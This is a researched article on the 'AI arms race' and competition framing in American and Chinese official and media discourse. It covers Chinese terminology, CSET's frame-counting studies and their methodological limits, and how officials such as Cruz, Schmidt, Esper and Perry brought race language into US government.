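# The AI Arms Race Framing in American and Chinese Official and Media Discourse

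## What arms race language is and how it is counted

Since the mid-2010s, politicians, officials, journalists and researchers in the United States and China have often described the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest between the two countries. Their vocabulary ranges from business and sport to war. In 2025 the American senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" and said that "the way to beat China in the AI race" was to innovate faster, without European-style regulation. The law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes him as an example of a routine argument in Washington. Chinese diplomats have objected to talk of this kind, though the official statement quoted by He and Heeks in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* concerns relations in general, not AI. It accuses "some political forces in the US" of "pushing our two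 countries to the brink of a new Cold War". The same article also cites Chinese military lawmakers and experts who, more like Cruz, call AI-enabled military capabilities "a focal point in major power competition".

Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects stand out and a certain response seems natural. *The Psychology of Framing* (Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) reviews the research and notes that scholars have never agreed on one definition. It distinguishes the knowledge in a reader's head from the words that call it up. In its account, the word "competition" calls up competitors, winners, losers, rank and score, whether the event is a basketball game or an election. So a writer who describes AI as a competition suggests, without arguing for it, that somebody will lose.

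Loose definitions make arms race language hard to count. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) cites four tests for a frame from the communication scholars Cappella and Jamieson. A frame must have recognisable wording, be commonly used by journalists, differ clearly from other frames, and be recognisable to people other than the researcher. Arms race language does well on the first test because "arms race" and "Sputnik moment" (after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957) are fixed phrases. It does worse on the third because writers easily shift from one kind of rivalry to another.

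### From competition to cold war

Of the usual English terms, "competition" is the mildest, since two firms can compete for years and both grow. "Race" adds a finishing line and a winner. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, studied 300,000 words of talk about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States, and found that technology companies favoured race metaphors. Stone argues that a race has a prize everybody is assumed to want, while the identities of the opponents matter little. The rules of a race prevent cheating but leave no room to ask whether anyone should be racing.

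"Arms race" implies that the other side is an enemy and that its progress is a military threat. "Cold war" also brings to mind a history of rival ideologies, blocs, decades of hostility, and pressure on smaller countries to choose a side.

The break between the second and third rungs matters most. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (Heeks and He, 2024), a University of Manchester working paper later published in longer form under the same title in an Oxford journal, describes it most carefully. It separates "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" from "AI race" and "AI competition". A speaker who uses the first pair engages in what international relations scholars call securitisation, which means treating the other state as a danger so great that it justifies exceptional measures. The first pair also carries military images and values and recalls the American–Soviet conflict. It has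 these associations whether or not AI fits the definition of an arms race, which is a separate dispute.

For the Oxford version, He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that used the term "AI cold war", along with policy documents that they selected by hand because there were too many to review in full. Writers who accept the term point to military spending on AI and worsening relations. Critics reply that it exaggerates Chinese capabilities, serves technology firms and defence contractors, and damages cooperation. A smaller group accepts that some of the security worries are real but objects to the term's consequences. Because He and Heeks selected texts that contained the phrase, their review is good evidence of how people argue over it but doesn't measure how common it is.

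An experiment on climate change suggests that the choice of wording can change what readers think. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, gave people a short article that described American efforts to cut carbon emissions as a war, a race or an issue. Readers of the war version saw more urgency and risk than readers of the race version, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. Responses to the issue version tended to fall between the two, so race wording seems to have stirred people less than no metaphor at all. The result may not carry over to AI, where the opponent is a foreign country.

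In practice, people mix the ladder's terms. He and Heeks trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a 2018 *Wired* article that referred to a "new cold war arms race". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* files Cruz's remark under the "arms race narrative", although the quoted words contain no military term and would count only as race language under the stricter usage.

### The Chinese terms

Chinese has its own ladder, and the rungs do not line up exactly with the English ones.

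| Term | Literal meaning | Tone |
|---|---|---|
| 竞争 (*jìngzhēng*), competition | "compete" and "contend" | The general word, as usual for shops and job applicants as for states |
| 竞赛 (*jìngsài*), race or contest | "compete" and "match" | Neutral by itself; also the word for a school mathematics contest |
| 博弈 (*bóyì*), strategic contest | two old words for playing board games | Cool and calculating; also the "game" in "game theory" |
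| 争霸 (*zhēngbà*), struggle for hegemony | "contend" and "hegemon" | Grand in sport and entertainment, accusing in politics |
| 军备竞赛 (*jūnbèi jìngsài*), arms race | "armaments" and "contest" | Military, and usually a bad thing |

The first term, "competition", has already caused a quarrel. When American officials began to use it about China, they insisted that it did not imply hostility. The Diplomat's *Does Sino-US Competition Mean a Zero Sum Game?* (2019) argued that people in China understand it as a life-or-death struggle, because the second character of 竞争 ("competition") also appears in 战争 ("war"). This argument relies too heavily on etymology, given how ordinary the word 竞争 is. The article's stronger evidence is Beijing's reply, in which it called on Washington to give up its "cold-war and zero-sum mindset". In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. The Chinese term is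 零和博弈, which ends in the word 博弈.

博弈 is hard to translate into English because "game" sounds too light and "rivalry" too heated. According to China Policy's glossary entry *game of interest 利益博弈 lìyì bóyì*, the word suggests disguised conflict and divided agendas in the domestic phrase 利益博弈, "game of interests". A Chinese analyst who writes of a 博弈 over AI implies that both sides are thinking several moves ahead, without saying whether they are enemies.

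争霸 is more politically loaded. Chinese leaders have long said that China will never seek hegemony, so in political writing the word usually describes what other powers do. Elsewhere it is harmless, as in the Chinese title of the computer game *StarCraft*. A search for 争霸 near "AI" would therefore return reports about programs that play the game. A search for 竞赛 would also return reports about robotics contests for teenagers.

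### Motivating, explaining and criticising

Even a correct match does not show why the writer used the phrase. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorted uses by purpose in *Mainframes*, an early study of AI rivalry in the news. A motivating use calls for a change, as when Cruz gives the race as the reason for lighter regulation. An explaining use describes the state of the world, as in the *Wired* headline "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race". A criticising use objects to the framing itself.

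A word count treats criticism of the arms race framing, such as "we reject an arms race", as use of it. In 2026 the British trade paper *Computer Weekly* ran the headline "Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging". The story concerned a collection of essays from Cambridge that, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), was meant to challenge the picture of AI as a zero-sum competition. A program that searches for "AI arms race" counts that headline the same way it counts a general using the phrase to demand a bigger budget.

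Counting mentions that reject the phrase along with those that endorse it is fine for measuring how often readers meet the phrase, but it is a serious error when measuring who believes in the race. The error also affects the two countries' counts unequally. He and Heeks note that Beijing uses "cold war mentality" to condemn American limits on Chinese access to technology. A search for "cold war" in Chinese official texts will therefore return many complaints about cold war thinking, which a careless reader of the total could mistake for examples of it.

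### How researchers count

A dictionary search takes the least work. Researchers choose a body of texts, keep those that mention AI, list words that suggest an arms race, and have a computer find each text where one of those words appears close to "AI". *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues 2021), CSET's second study of English-language news, set the distance at 20 characters, or three to four words, and listed terms such as "Sputnik", "arms race", "battle", "competition" and "rivalry". This rule catches "the AI arms race" but misses "an arms race over who builds the best AI", where 26 characters separate the two terms. It also catches irrelevant uses, such as a mention of a school's AI competition.

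Hand-coding replaces the list with human judgement. *RheFrameDetect* (Ghosh and Loustaunau, 2021) describes the procedure for about 19,000 news documents. CSET analysts first marked the competition frame in a small set of articles. The team used these to write a guide with examples and counter-examples, tested it on hired annotators, and revised it several times. Under the guide, "trade war" does not count unless the passage is about AI, and a company "under fire" does not count because only one actor is involved. A Chinese firm that "beats" Facebook in speech recognition does count. Because the frame includes ordinary business rivalry as well as race and arms race language, its total is weak evidence by itself of how common arms race language is.

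To test the guide, two annotators independently coded a tenth of the documents. They agreed on 97 percent of documents and 87 percent of paragraphs. Both figures make the method look more reliable than it is, because the framing is rare. Coders found it in 942 of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI, or 6.7 percent, and two people marking articles at random at that rate would agree about 88 percent of the time. Coders marked about 7 percent of paragraphs, and random marking at that rate would produce 87 percent agreement, the same as the reported figure. Ghosh and Loustaunau may have calculated paragraph agreement differently, for example only over paragraphs that at least one coder had marked, in which case 87 percent would be respectable. Otherwise, their annotators could agree on which articles contained the framing but did hardly better than chance on which paragraphs did.

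Hand coding and dictionary searches can give very different results. In the hand-coded articles from LexisNexis, a large news database, annotators found the competition frame in 649 of 9,984 articles about AI, or 6.5 percent. Imbrie and colleagues searched the same database with their dictionary and found it in 1,702 of 125,567, or 1.4 percent. The outlets and years differ somewhat, so method cannot explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a good part. Imbrie and colleagues also read 250 articles in which the search had found none of the four frames they were studying, and judged six to be misses. At that rate, the search would have missed about 2,900 of the roughly 122,000 articles it passed over, nearly as many as the 3,207 in which it found at least one frame.

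Researchers now also use language models for the coding. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested these models against word-based methods, older trained classifiers and manual coding. They had to develop a new reference set of articles for this comparison, so machine coding still requires an agreed standard.

Whatever the method, the result can be a count or a share, and the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a newspaper prints 200 articles about AI in one year, and 10 of them mention an arms race. Some years later it prints 4,000, and 40 mention one. The count has quadrupled, but the share has fallen from 5 percent to 1 percent. Readers do meet the phrase four times as often, but only because the paper writes more about AI, not because its journalists have become keener on the framing. To support their remark that the term "AI cold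 war" was spreading, Heeks and He report in a footnote that 12 sources on Google Scholar contained it in 2019 and 24 in 2023. Without the number of papers about AI in each year, a reader can't tell whether the term's share rose or fell.

Shares can also mislead because they depend on the total number of articles counted. Two press release services, PR Newswire and PRWeb, supplied 38 percent of the AI articles in *Contending Frames*. More product announcements lower the share of any political framing, even if journalists' coverage stays the same.

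### Comparing the two countries

Choosing outlets is harder still when comparing countries. The LexisNexis collection lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, and Imbrie and colleagues warn that adding or removing sources would change their results. Ownership also complicates comparisons with China. American newspapers are mostly private, so a rise in their arms race language reflects the decisions of many editors. *People's Daily* belongs to the Communist Party, and Hall and Pu, in *Dare to Fight or Dare to Struggle?*, call the news agency Xinhua an official mouthpiece, so a rise in such language there may reflect a single instruction. Counts from state media are therefore more comparable to counts from White House statements than to counts from *The New York Times*.

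Official texts have gaps as well. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach compared 81 American, Chinese and European documents and found that the Chinese ones focused more on the economy and society than on military uses. They limit this finding to publicly accessible documents. Beijing may think less about military AI than Washington does, or it may publish less about it.

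A study of Chinese rhetoric that relies on English translations partly reflects the translators' word choices. Hall and Pu discuss the slogan 敢于斗争, which several Western news outlets have translated as "dare to fight". An essay in *Foreign Affairs* used that translation as evidence that Xi Jinping says he is preparing for war. Hall and Pu prefer "dare to struggle", because the noun 斗争 is the "struggle" in the Chinese for "class struggle" and Party texts also apply it to corruption and bureaucracy. *Translation Matters*, a commentary by the Washington think tank CSIS on a 2020 State Department report about China, makes the more general point that evidence of another government's intentions often comes in a foreign language, and that translation affects what it means.

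Using China's own English versions does not solve the problem, since Beijing often writes one text for readers at home and another for readers abroad. *What's Lost in Translation?*, published by China Focus, reports a comparison of passages from 91 speeches and policy documents, issued between 2013 and 2019, with their official English translations. The comparison found important differences, which are unlikely to be due to incompetence because the translators were highly trained civil servants. *'Hawkish' interpretations rise as US-China discourse gets lost in translation*, republished by Pearls and Irritations, describes a January 2025 phone call in which the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, used a proverb that amounts to "you had better know what you are doing" to the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The official English text read "I hope you will act accordingly", and Rubio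 later denied having received any warning.

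## Counts of the framing in English-language news, 2012 to 2020

In their November 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay *Beyond the AI Arms Race*, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reported that there were fewer than 300 Google results for "AI arms race" before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time they wrote. They added that a new article on the subject was appearing in LexisNexis almost every week.

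The smaller Google figure deserves more trust than the larger one. *Climategate, Tiger, and Google hit counts*, a linguist's 2009 post on Language Log, explains why. When a search has fewer than about 700 results, Google tries to deliver all of them, so a reader can page to the end and count them. Above that, the reader has only Google's estimate, and in 2009 those estimates were inconsistent. Adding a word to a search should narrow it, but Google estimated 13 million pages for "Tiger Woods" and 128 million for "Tiger Woods" plus "car".

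Google seems to have fixed faults of that kind by 2015, but Davis (2015) found another in *A difference of a factor of 70,000 between hit counts and results*. For the exact phrase "it is you who are mad", Google reported about 2,840,000 results but returned only 40. A search for "AI arms race" is of the same type. Totals from different dates are even harder to compare. In *Googleology is Bad Science*, Kilgarriff (2007) repeated 30 searches after a day and found that 6 of the totals had changed by a factor of two. In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Search Engine Index Size*, van den Bosch, Bogers and de Kunder estimated daily how many pages Google covered, over nearly nine years to 2015. The estimates varied widely, largely because Google kept changing its systems.

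All these tests predate 2018, so they don't prove that 50,000 was wrong. But even a correct total would be a poor measure of news coverage, because it would include blog posts and copied pages, and nobody could calculate what share of all pages about AI it represented. Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding were surely right that the phrase had spread. Their LexisNexis figure of an article a week gives a better idea of the scale. That is about fifty articles a year, in a database from which CSET later drew 7.9 million for a nine-year study.

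### Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs

CSET counted the framing twice, each time in a defined set of outlets. For *Mainframes*, published in August 2020, it used more than 4,000 English-language articles that the news agency Reuters, the American military affairs site *Defense One* and the journal *Foreign Affairs* ran from 2012 to 2019. Coders marked the competition frame, including phrases such as "supremacy in Europe" and "battle for talent", and recorded the purpose of each use.

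The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most uses were explanatory, though the shares of motivating and criticising uses increased. Purpose depended heavily on the outlet. *Defense One*, which publishes opinion and analysis alongside news, had more motivating and criticising uses than Reuters. In the United States, the people behind the motivating uses came mostly from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, CSET found them most often in the French and Russian governments.

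China's government is not on that short list. This does not show that Chinese officials avoided the framing, because the three English-language outlets quote them far less than they quote American officials. Still, the result fits badly with the idea that both governments were using the framing against each other.

The study's findings also rest on fewer articles than "more than 4,000" suggests. Ghosh and Loustaunau, who worked under contract to CSET with articles it supplied, give a breakdown by outlet. It covers 4,088 AI articles from the same years, so this is almost certainly the same collection. Coders found the frame in 249 of 3,496 Reuters articles (7.1 percent), 43 of 537 from *Defense One* (8.0 percent) and one of 55 from *Foreign Affairs*. The total is 293 articles in eight years, or about 37 a year, and 85 percent of them came from Reuters. AI coverage was thinner in 2015 than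 later, so that year's peak may have depended on a couple of dozen articles. The one *Foreign Affairs* article could be the essay by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, which would qualify by its title.

*Defense One*, a site for people who work in defence, apparently described AI as a rivalry about as often as Reuters, a general news agency, did. The gap between them is small enough to be due to chance, but they used the description for different purposes.

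### What the coders marked

Ghosh and Loustaunau wanted software that could track the framing in close to real time without paying people to read articles. They trained their detector, RheFrameDetect, on the hand-coded articles from these three outlets and from a further LexisNexis sample. A keyword search finds articles that mention AI, one classifier picks out those that contain the frame, a second picks out the relevant paragraphs, and a final step locates the words that express the frame. The article classifier converts each article's full text into several hundred numbers that represent its content, and it learns in training which patterns of numbers go with the frame.

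The article step worked poorly. The best-balanced versions found about a quarter of the articles that coders had marked, and roughly half of the articles they flagged were false alarms. Other settings found two-thirds of the marked articles, but more than four in five of their flags were wrong. The paragraph step did much better. Its best version, trained on the exact words that coders had highlighted, found 87 percent of the marked paragraphs, and about three-quarters of the paragraphs it flagged were correct. Judging by the paragraph counts, however, this test covered only articles in which people had already found the frame. In actual use, the paragraph step would search only the articles that the article step had flagged. If the article step missed three-quarters of the cases, the two steps together would find perhaps a fifth.

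This is probably because the framing takes up so little of each article. Coders marked 1,503 paragraphs in 942 articles, or one or two paragraphs per article out of an average of about 23. A passing remark about China hardly changes the numbers that represent the whole text. Most of the articles in any total for the competition frame are therefore mainly about something else.

Ghosh and Loustaunau also print five sample passages with the coders' highlighting, and none involves a rivalry between states. In one, a commentator named Cramer says Amazon is "ahead of everybody else" in machine learning. In another, carmakers "compete" for engineers in Silicon Valley. The third is about a web development firm called Enterprise Monkey and its growing leadership in AI, and the fourth is about Amazon, Microsoft and IBM fighting over online video. The last describes a robot contest in which several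 machines failed to get out of a car.

These passages were chosen to show how the software works, so they may not be typical. The description of the robot contest fits the finals of a challenge run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, in June 2015, the year the share peaked. In a small collection, a few reports from an actual competition could noticeably raise the figure for "AI competition".

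### Four frames in 7.9 million articles

For *Contending Frames*, published in May 2021, Imbrie and colleagues used a computer search instead of coders and expanded the sample from three outlets to 325. They searched 7.9 million articles from American national, newswire and trade sources, of which 125,567 mentioned AI. Their search for the competition frame required a rivalry word within 20 characters of "AI".

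They also searched for three rival frames. "Killer robots" covers weapons that choose and attack targets without human supervision. "World without work" covers machines that replace human labour, and "economic gold rush" covers AI as a source of enormous wealth.

| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles, 2020 | Share of AI articles, 2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
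| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

In 2020 the competition frame had almost as many articles as the other three together, but this comparison depends on the word lists used to count them. The competition list included everyday newsroom words such as "battle", "conflict" and "competition", whereas the killer robots list included specialist terms such as "slaughterbots" and "Martens Clause" (a principle in the laws of war). However, the competition words counted only when they appeared right next to a mention of AI, while most words on the other lists counted anywhere in an article that mentioned it. The first difference raises the competition frame's count relative to the others and the second lowers it, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. The ranking of the frames is therefore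 less reliable than the trend within each frame, which is measured with a single list.

### A rising count and a level share

The search found about 56,000 AI articles in 2020, if 728 articles were 1.3 percent of the total (728 ÷ 0.013). Because the percentage is rounded, the total could be anywhere from roughly 54,000 to 58,000. The figures for the other frames imply similar totals.

About 45 percent of all the AI articles in the collection were from 2020. Of the roughly 69,600 AI articles from 2012 to 2019, 974, or 1.4 percent, used the competition frame. The number of articles using the frame in 2020 was six times the yearly average for the previous eight years, but their share of AI articles was about the same or slightly lower.

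Imbrie and colleagues report that the share increased between 2012 and 2020, but also that it peaked in 2015, declined and then levelled out. Both can be true if it levelled out above where it started. Someone could therefore make the framing appear to be taking over or fading by choosing 2012 or 2015 as the starting year.

Some of the growth in the count may come from changes in LexisNexis, which adds and loses sources over time. Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for this. They kept outlets that appear only in 2020, although they say their main conclusions hold either way. A larger database would increase the count of every frame, and of AI articles generally, even if newspapers printed the same articles.

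The fall in the share after 2015 is harder to interpret. In *Mainframes*, CSET took the same pattern as a sign that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse. Another possible explanation is that more and more articles mentioned AI without being about it. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, show how large that problem can be. They collected 48,201 articles containing "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from 12 English-language news organisations, published between 2022 and 2024. They then used a language model to identify each article's three central topics and kept only the 8,924 articles, less than a fifth, that had AI among them. Some of the rest mentioned AI in passing and others were false matches, such as stories about Air India.

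If the same fraction applied to CSET's 2020 articles, the 56,000 would shrink to about 10,000. The competition frame's share would then be about 7 percent instead of 1.3 percent, provided that all 728 articles survived the filter. The outlets and years are different, so 7 percent isn't a better estimate, but it shows how much the share depends on the total used. If passing mentions multiplied after 2015, as they probably did once companies began to advertise AI in their products, the share would have fallen even if reporters wrote about rivalry exactly as they had before.

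The year 2015 may also have been unusual in itself. Three of the four frames reached their highest share that year, including killer robots and world without work, which have little to do with rivalry between countries. Imbrie and colleagues connect the killer robots peak with the publicity work of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Also in 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, which warned that "starting a military AI arms race is a bad idea". Press reports that quoted this sentence would match the search for the competition frame, and those that also mentioned autonomous weapons would match the killer robots search. Part of the peak in arms race language may therefore have come from people who were trying to prevent an arms race. This is a guess that *Contending Frames* can't test, because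 Imbrie and colleagues did not code purpose the second time.

### Business news and press releases

PR Newswire, which distributes announcements that companies pay to publish, was the largest source of the competition frame, with 380 of the 1,702 articles. Two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, bring the total to 509, or 30 percent. Another 17 percent came from four outlets for investors: Morningstar, TheStreet.com, Seeking Alpha and *Investor's Business Daily*. *The New York Times* contributed 105 articles and CNN 119.

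Much of the competition described in these articles seems to have been commercial, judging by the organisations they named. Companies made up 56 percent of the organisations mentioned alongside the competition frame, and Google was named most often. American government bodies made up 17 percent and foreign governments 1.4 percent. The last figure probably understates China's place, since a country's name may not count as an organisation. Donald Trump was the individual mentioned most often, so politics also featured in the coverage. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that later researchers separate commercial competition from the rivalry between the United States and China.

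PR Newswire also supplied 28 percent of all AI articles, or about 35,000, so only about 1.1 percent of its AI articles contained the frame. The share was nearly 3 percent for *The New York Times* and about 3 percent for *Forbes*. These figures are rough because the published percentages are rounded, but the gap is too big for rounding to explain. Without the three press release services, the competition frame's share for the whole period would be about 1.7 percent instead of 1.4.

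With those articles removed, the competition frame would also keep its lead, with 1,193 articles against 610 for world without work, 444 for killer robots and 369 for the gold rush. The gold rush frame loses the most, as one would expect of a frame about getting rich.

The weakest claim in *Contending Frames* is about how the framing spread. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that talk of AI rivalry hardened among foreign policy specialists between 2012 and 2015 and then reached the general public, whose outlets "converged" on the competition frame. Their evidence about specialists comes from the three outlets in *Mainframes*. Yet *Defense One* and *Foreign Affairs* together supplied only 44 of the 293 articles in which coders found the frame, and the third outlet, Reuters, is not a specialist publication. The comparison also sets hand coding against a keyword search. General outlets were also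 less uniform than the theory requires. *The New York Times* published more articles with the killer robots frame (121) than with the competition frame (105), and Fox News published more with the world without work frame (29) than with the competition frame (23). CNN did favour competition, by about two to one over each of the other threat frames.

Even so, only 2.6 percent of the AI articles contained any of the four frames. After allowing for articles that the search missed, Imbrie and colleagues estimated that more than 95 percent contained none. Much of that coverage was financial reporting or product news. *Mainframes* opens with headlines about an AI arms race from *Wired*, Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*, but such headlines were not typical of AI coverage in these years.

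### The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post

CSET's collections were overwhelmingly American, apart from Reuters. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, analysed 3,055 articles from *The Washington Post* and Hong Kong's English-language *South China Morning Post* to compare how the two papers portrayed the contest between the United States and China for leadership in AI. They combined manual coding, a dictionary of words for recurring frames, and named entity recognition, in which software picks out the names of people, organisations and places. This improves on CSET's search in one respect, because recognising names can help to separate an article about Beijing and Washington from one about Google and Amazon.

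Both papers treated AI as powerful and useful for many purposes, but they differed over risk and conflict. *The Washington Post* appeared more critical of the technology, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Nguyen and Hekman attribute this to cultural differences. The Hong Kong paper's more positive tone does not make its coverage less competitive, since a paper can be enthusiastic about a race and countries usually gain global influence at each other's expense.

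The critical tone of *The Washington Post* may also have little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman, in their later collection, estimated that 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13 to 15 percent in China, India and the Middle East. North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41 percent, again well above the other regions. North American stories about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to draw a cautionary lesson, but this gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the general negativity of North American news, which suggests that some of the apparent American attitude to AI comes from how American outlets write news in general.

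The *South China Morning Post* also cannot represent the Chinese side as a whole. It is a commercial newspaper that publishes in English for readers in Hong Kong and abroad. Alibaba, a mainland technology company that develops AI, has owned it since 2016 and has its own reasons to favor stories about AI and growth. *People's Daily* and Xinhua write mainly in Chinese for people on the mainland, and the 3,055 articles don't show how often either outlet used arms race language.

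## How the framing entered American government, 2016 to 2021

In the news articles that CSET's coders read, the Americans who cited AI rivalry to demand action came mostly from the Senate, the technology sector and the Department of Defense. Between 2016 and 2021 a senator, a Google executive and a defence secretary each gave a speech on the subject, and the texts of all three survive. The language hardened over those years, and much of the change came from people who repeated the speakers' words in stronger terms.

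### The Senate, November 2016

On 30 November 2016, Ted Cruz chaired the first congressional hearing devoted solely to AI, titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". His opening statement, printed in full in a press release from the Office of Sen. Ted Cruz, *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, is mostly about medicine, cars and economic growth. Near the end he warned that "ceding leadership" to "China, Russia and other foreign governments" would put the United States at a technological disadvantage and could have implications for national security. He did not use the word "race". The closest he came was quoting a passage from *The Wall Street Journal* about Chinese internet companies "competing head-to-head" with American ones. His 2025 hearing had "Winning the AI Race" in its title.

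The witnesses did not challenge him. According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016), the panel agreed that the country must not give up its lead. Three of the five witnesses, Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University, later served on the national commission that advised Congress on how to keep that lead.

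Ten years later, Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* cited the statement as proof that Cruz had framed AI as a race with China since 2016. It also quoted him warning of "grave implications", although the press release says only "implications". He may have added "grave" when he spoke. Roll Call's reading is reasonable, because ceding a lead implies a rival, but a strict coder would code the 2016 text as competition.

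### Eric Schmidt's "Sputnik Moment"

On 1 November 2017 Eric Schmidt spoke at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank. He was executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and also chaired a board that advised the Pentagon on innovation. His language in CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), is much stronger than Cruz's. Summarising China's new national AI plan, he said that China would be level with the United States by 2020 and better by 2025, and that by 2030 "they will dominate the industries of AI". He then recalled that the Soviet satellite had led to the creation of NASA and that the United States had built its interstate highways in the same decade, and said, "This is that moment."

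"Sputnik moment" is a Cold War term, so it counts as arms race language. Schmidt openly used it to press for visas for foreign scientists, including Iranians, and more federal money for basic research. He said the country might act out of fear or out of a wish to lead, and "I don't care how we get there".

But Schmidt would not accept the phrase "arms race". He had just said that China would have caught up by 2020 and that its purposes for AI were commercial as well as military. Geoff Odlum of the State Department asked whether technology companies would accept limits on their products to prevent an AI arms race, and Schmidt asked whether Odlum expected one. Odlum said he did, misquoting Schmidt as having said that China would be ahead by 2020 and wanted AI for military purposes. Schmidt replied that China's progress worried him but "doesn't necessarily mean" an arms race.

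Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) says Schmidt disliked the term because calling AI a weapon is limiting at best and flatly inaccurate at worst. The transcript, which CNAS edited for clarity, does not include that explanation. The headline also presents a date from Schmidt's summary of the Chinese plan as his own forecast. Answering another question, he guessed that the American lead would last about five years and that the two countries might then be level. The *Washington Examiner*'s "Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence" went further, presenting a remark about industries as one about China's military.

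Scharre, the CNAS researcher who interviewed Schmidt on stage, asked whether the United States should stop some of the technology from going abroad. Schmidt doubted this would work, because the mathematics was widely understood and AI had no equivalent of the fissile material in a bomb. He later changed his mind, at least about the machines that make chips.

### Putin's remark and its American readers

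Two months before Schmidt spoke, on 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in a televised lesson that AI was the future of humankind. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world," he said. He added that nobody should gain a monopoly, and that if Russia came to lead, it would share its knowledge, as it did with nuclear technology.

American coverage mostly kept the first part of Putin's remarks. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, complained that "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as announcing that Russia would use AI to take over the world. Levine (2017), in *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, wrote that the reassuring half was "lost in the din". Most readers never saw the reassurance, though they might have doubted it coming from Putin.

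Elon Musk responded on 4 September by tweeting that "competition for AI superiority at national level" was the most likely cause of a third world war (Fortune, 2017). He meant this as a warning, like the 2015 open letter he had signed against a military AI arms race. The next day CNN published *Putin and Musk are right: Whoever masters AI will run the world* (2017), an opinion piece by the American security analyst Gregory Allen. He argued that AI would probably change warfare as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had, and that national security leaders in Washington and Beijing increasingly shared Putin's view.

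Taken by itself, Putin's sentence describes a race, with a leader and a prize but no weapons. It was probably useful in Washington because it came from a rival, so Americans who quoted it could present the race as already under way. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), in the *Texas National Security Review*, opens with the quotation and credits Putin with bringing AI to the forefront of international politics.

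### The Pentagon and the think tanks

By late 2019 the offer to share was gone, and members of the cabinet were using the language of a race. That November Mark Esper, the secretary of defence, spoke at a public conference held by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created the year before and Schmidt chaired. In *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, he says that whichever nation harnesses AI first will have "a decisive advantage on the battlefield" for many years, and adds, "We have to get there first." He also cites Putin's remark, without naming him, as evidence that Russia "has made its intentions equally clear".

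Later, in conversation, Esper said that "it seems cliché all the time, but this is the space race". Two years after Schmidt's speech, a defence secretary already thought the comparison was worn out but still used it. He also wanted Congress to pass a full budget, which it had not done, and told it that America's adversaries "are not slowing down".

Rick Perry, the energy secretary, was more dramatic at the same conference. His prepared text, *Secretary Perry Addresses the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (Perry, 2019), describes "an epic race for AI supremacy" against China and Russia. Perry's department grew out of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and he asked his listeners to imagine that America's enemies had built them first. He spoke mostly of a race rather than an arms race, but the distinction hardly matters when the precedent is the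 atomic bomb. He ended by echoing St Paul, asking the commission to "run the race", fight the good fight and win.

Think tanks gave these officials an audience and some of their material. Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, wrote in 2019 that the United States was losing "a crucial race for AI dominance" and that Xi Jinping had declared "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project around AI". CNAS was more deeply involved. In March 2018 it presented a task force on AI with Scharre as executive director, and in January 2020 it held an event on its own AI strategy, where Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, gave the opening remarks. Work had been in the audience for Schmidt's speech in 2017, and Moore had spoken at the same conference. Work, Schmidt and Moore all served on the NSCAI. Counting everyone who spoke of an AI race in these years would therefore overstate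 the number of independent voices.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress set up the 15-member commission through the defence authorisation act for 2019, with Schmidt as chair and Work as vice-chair. Schmidt later added a political argument, saying that Chinese leadership in AI could spread high-tech authoritarianism worldwide, as Vanian reported in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* (2020). The commission published its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021, according to The War Zone's *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021).

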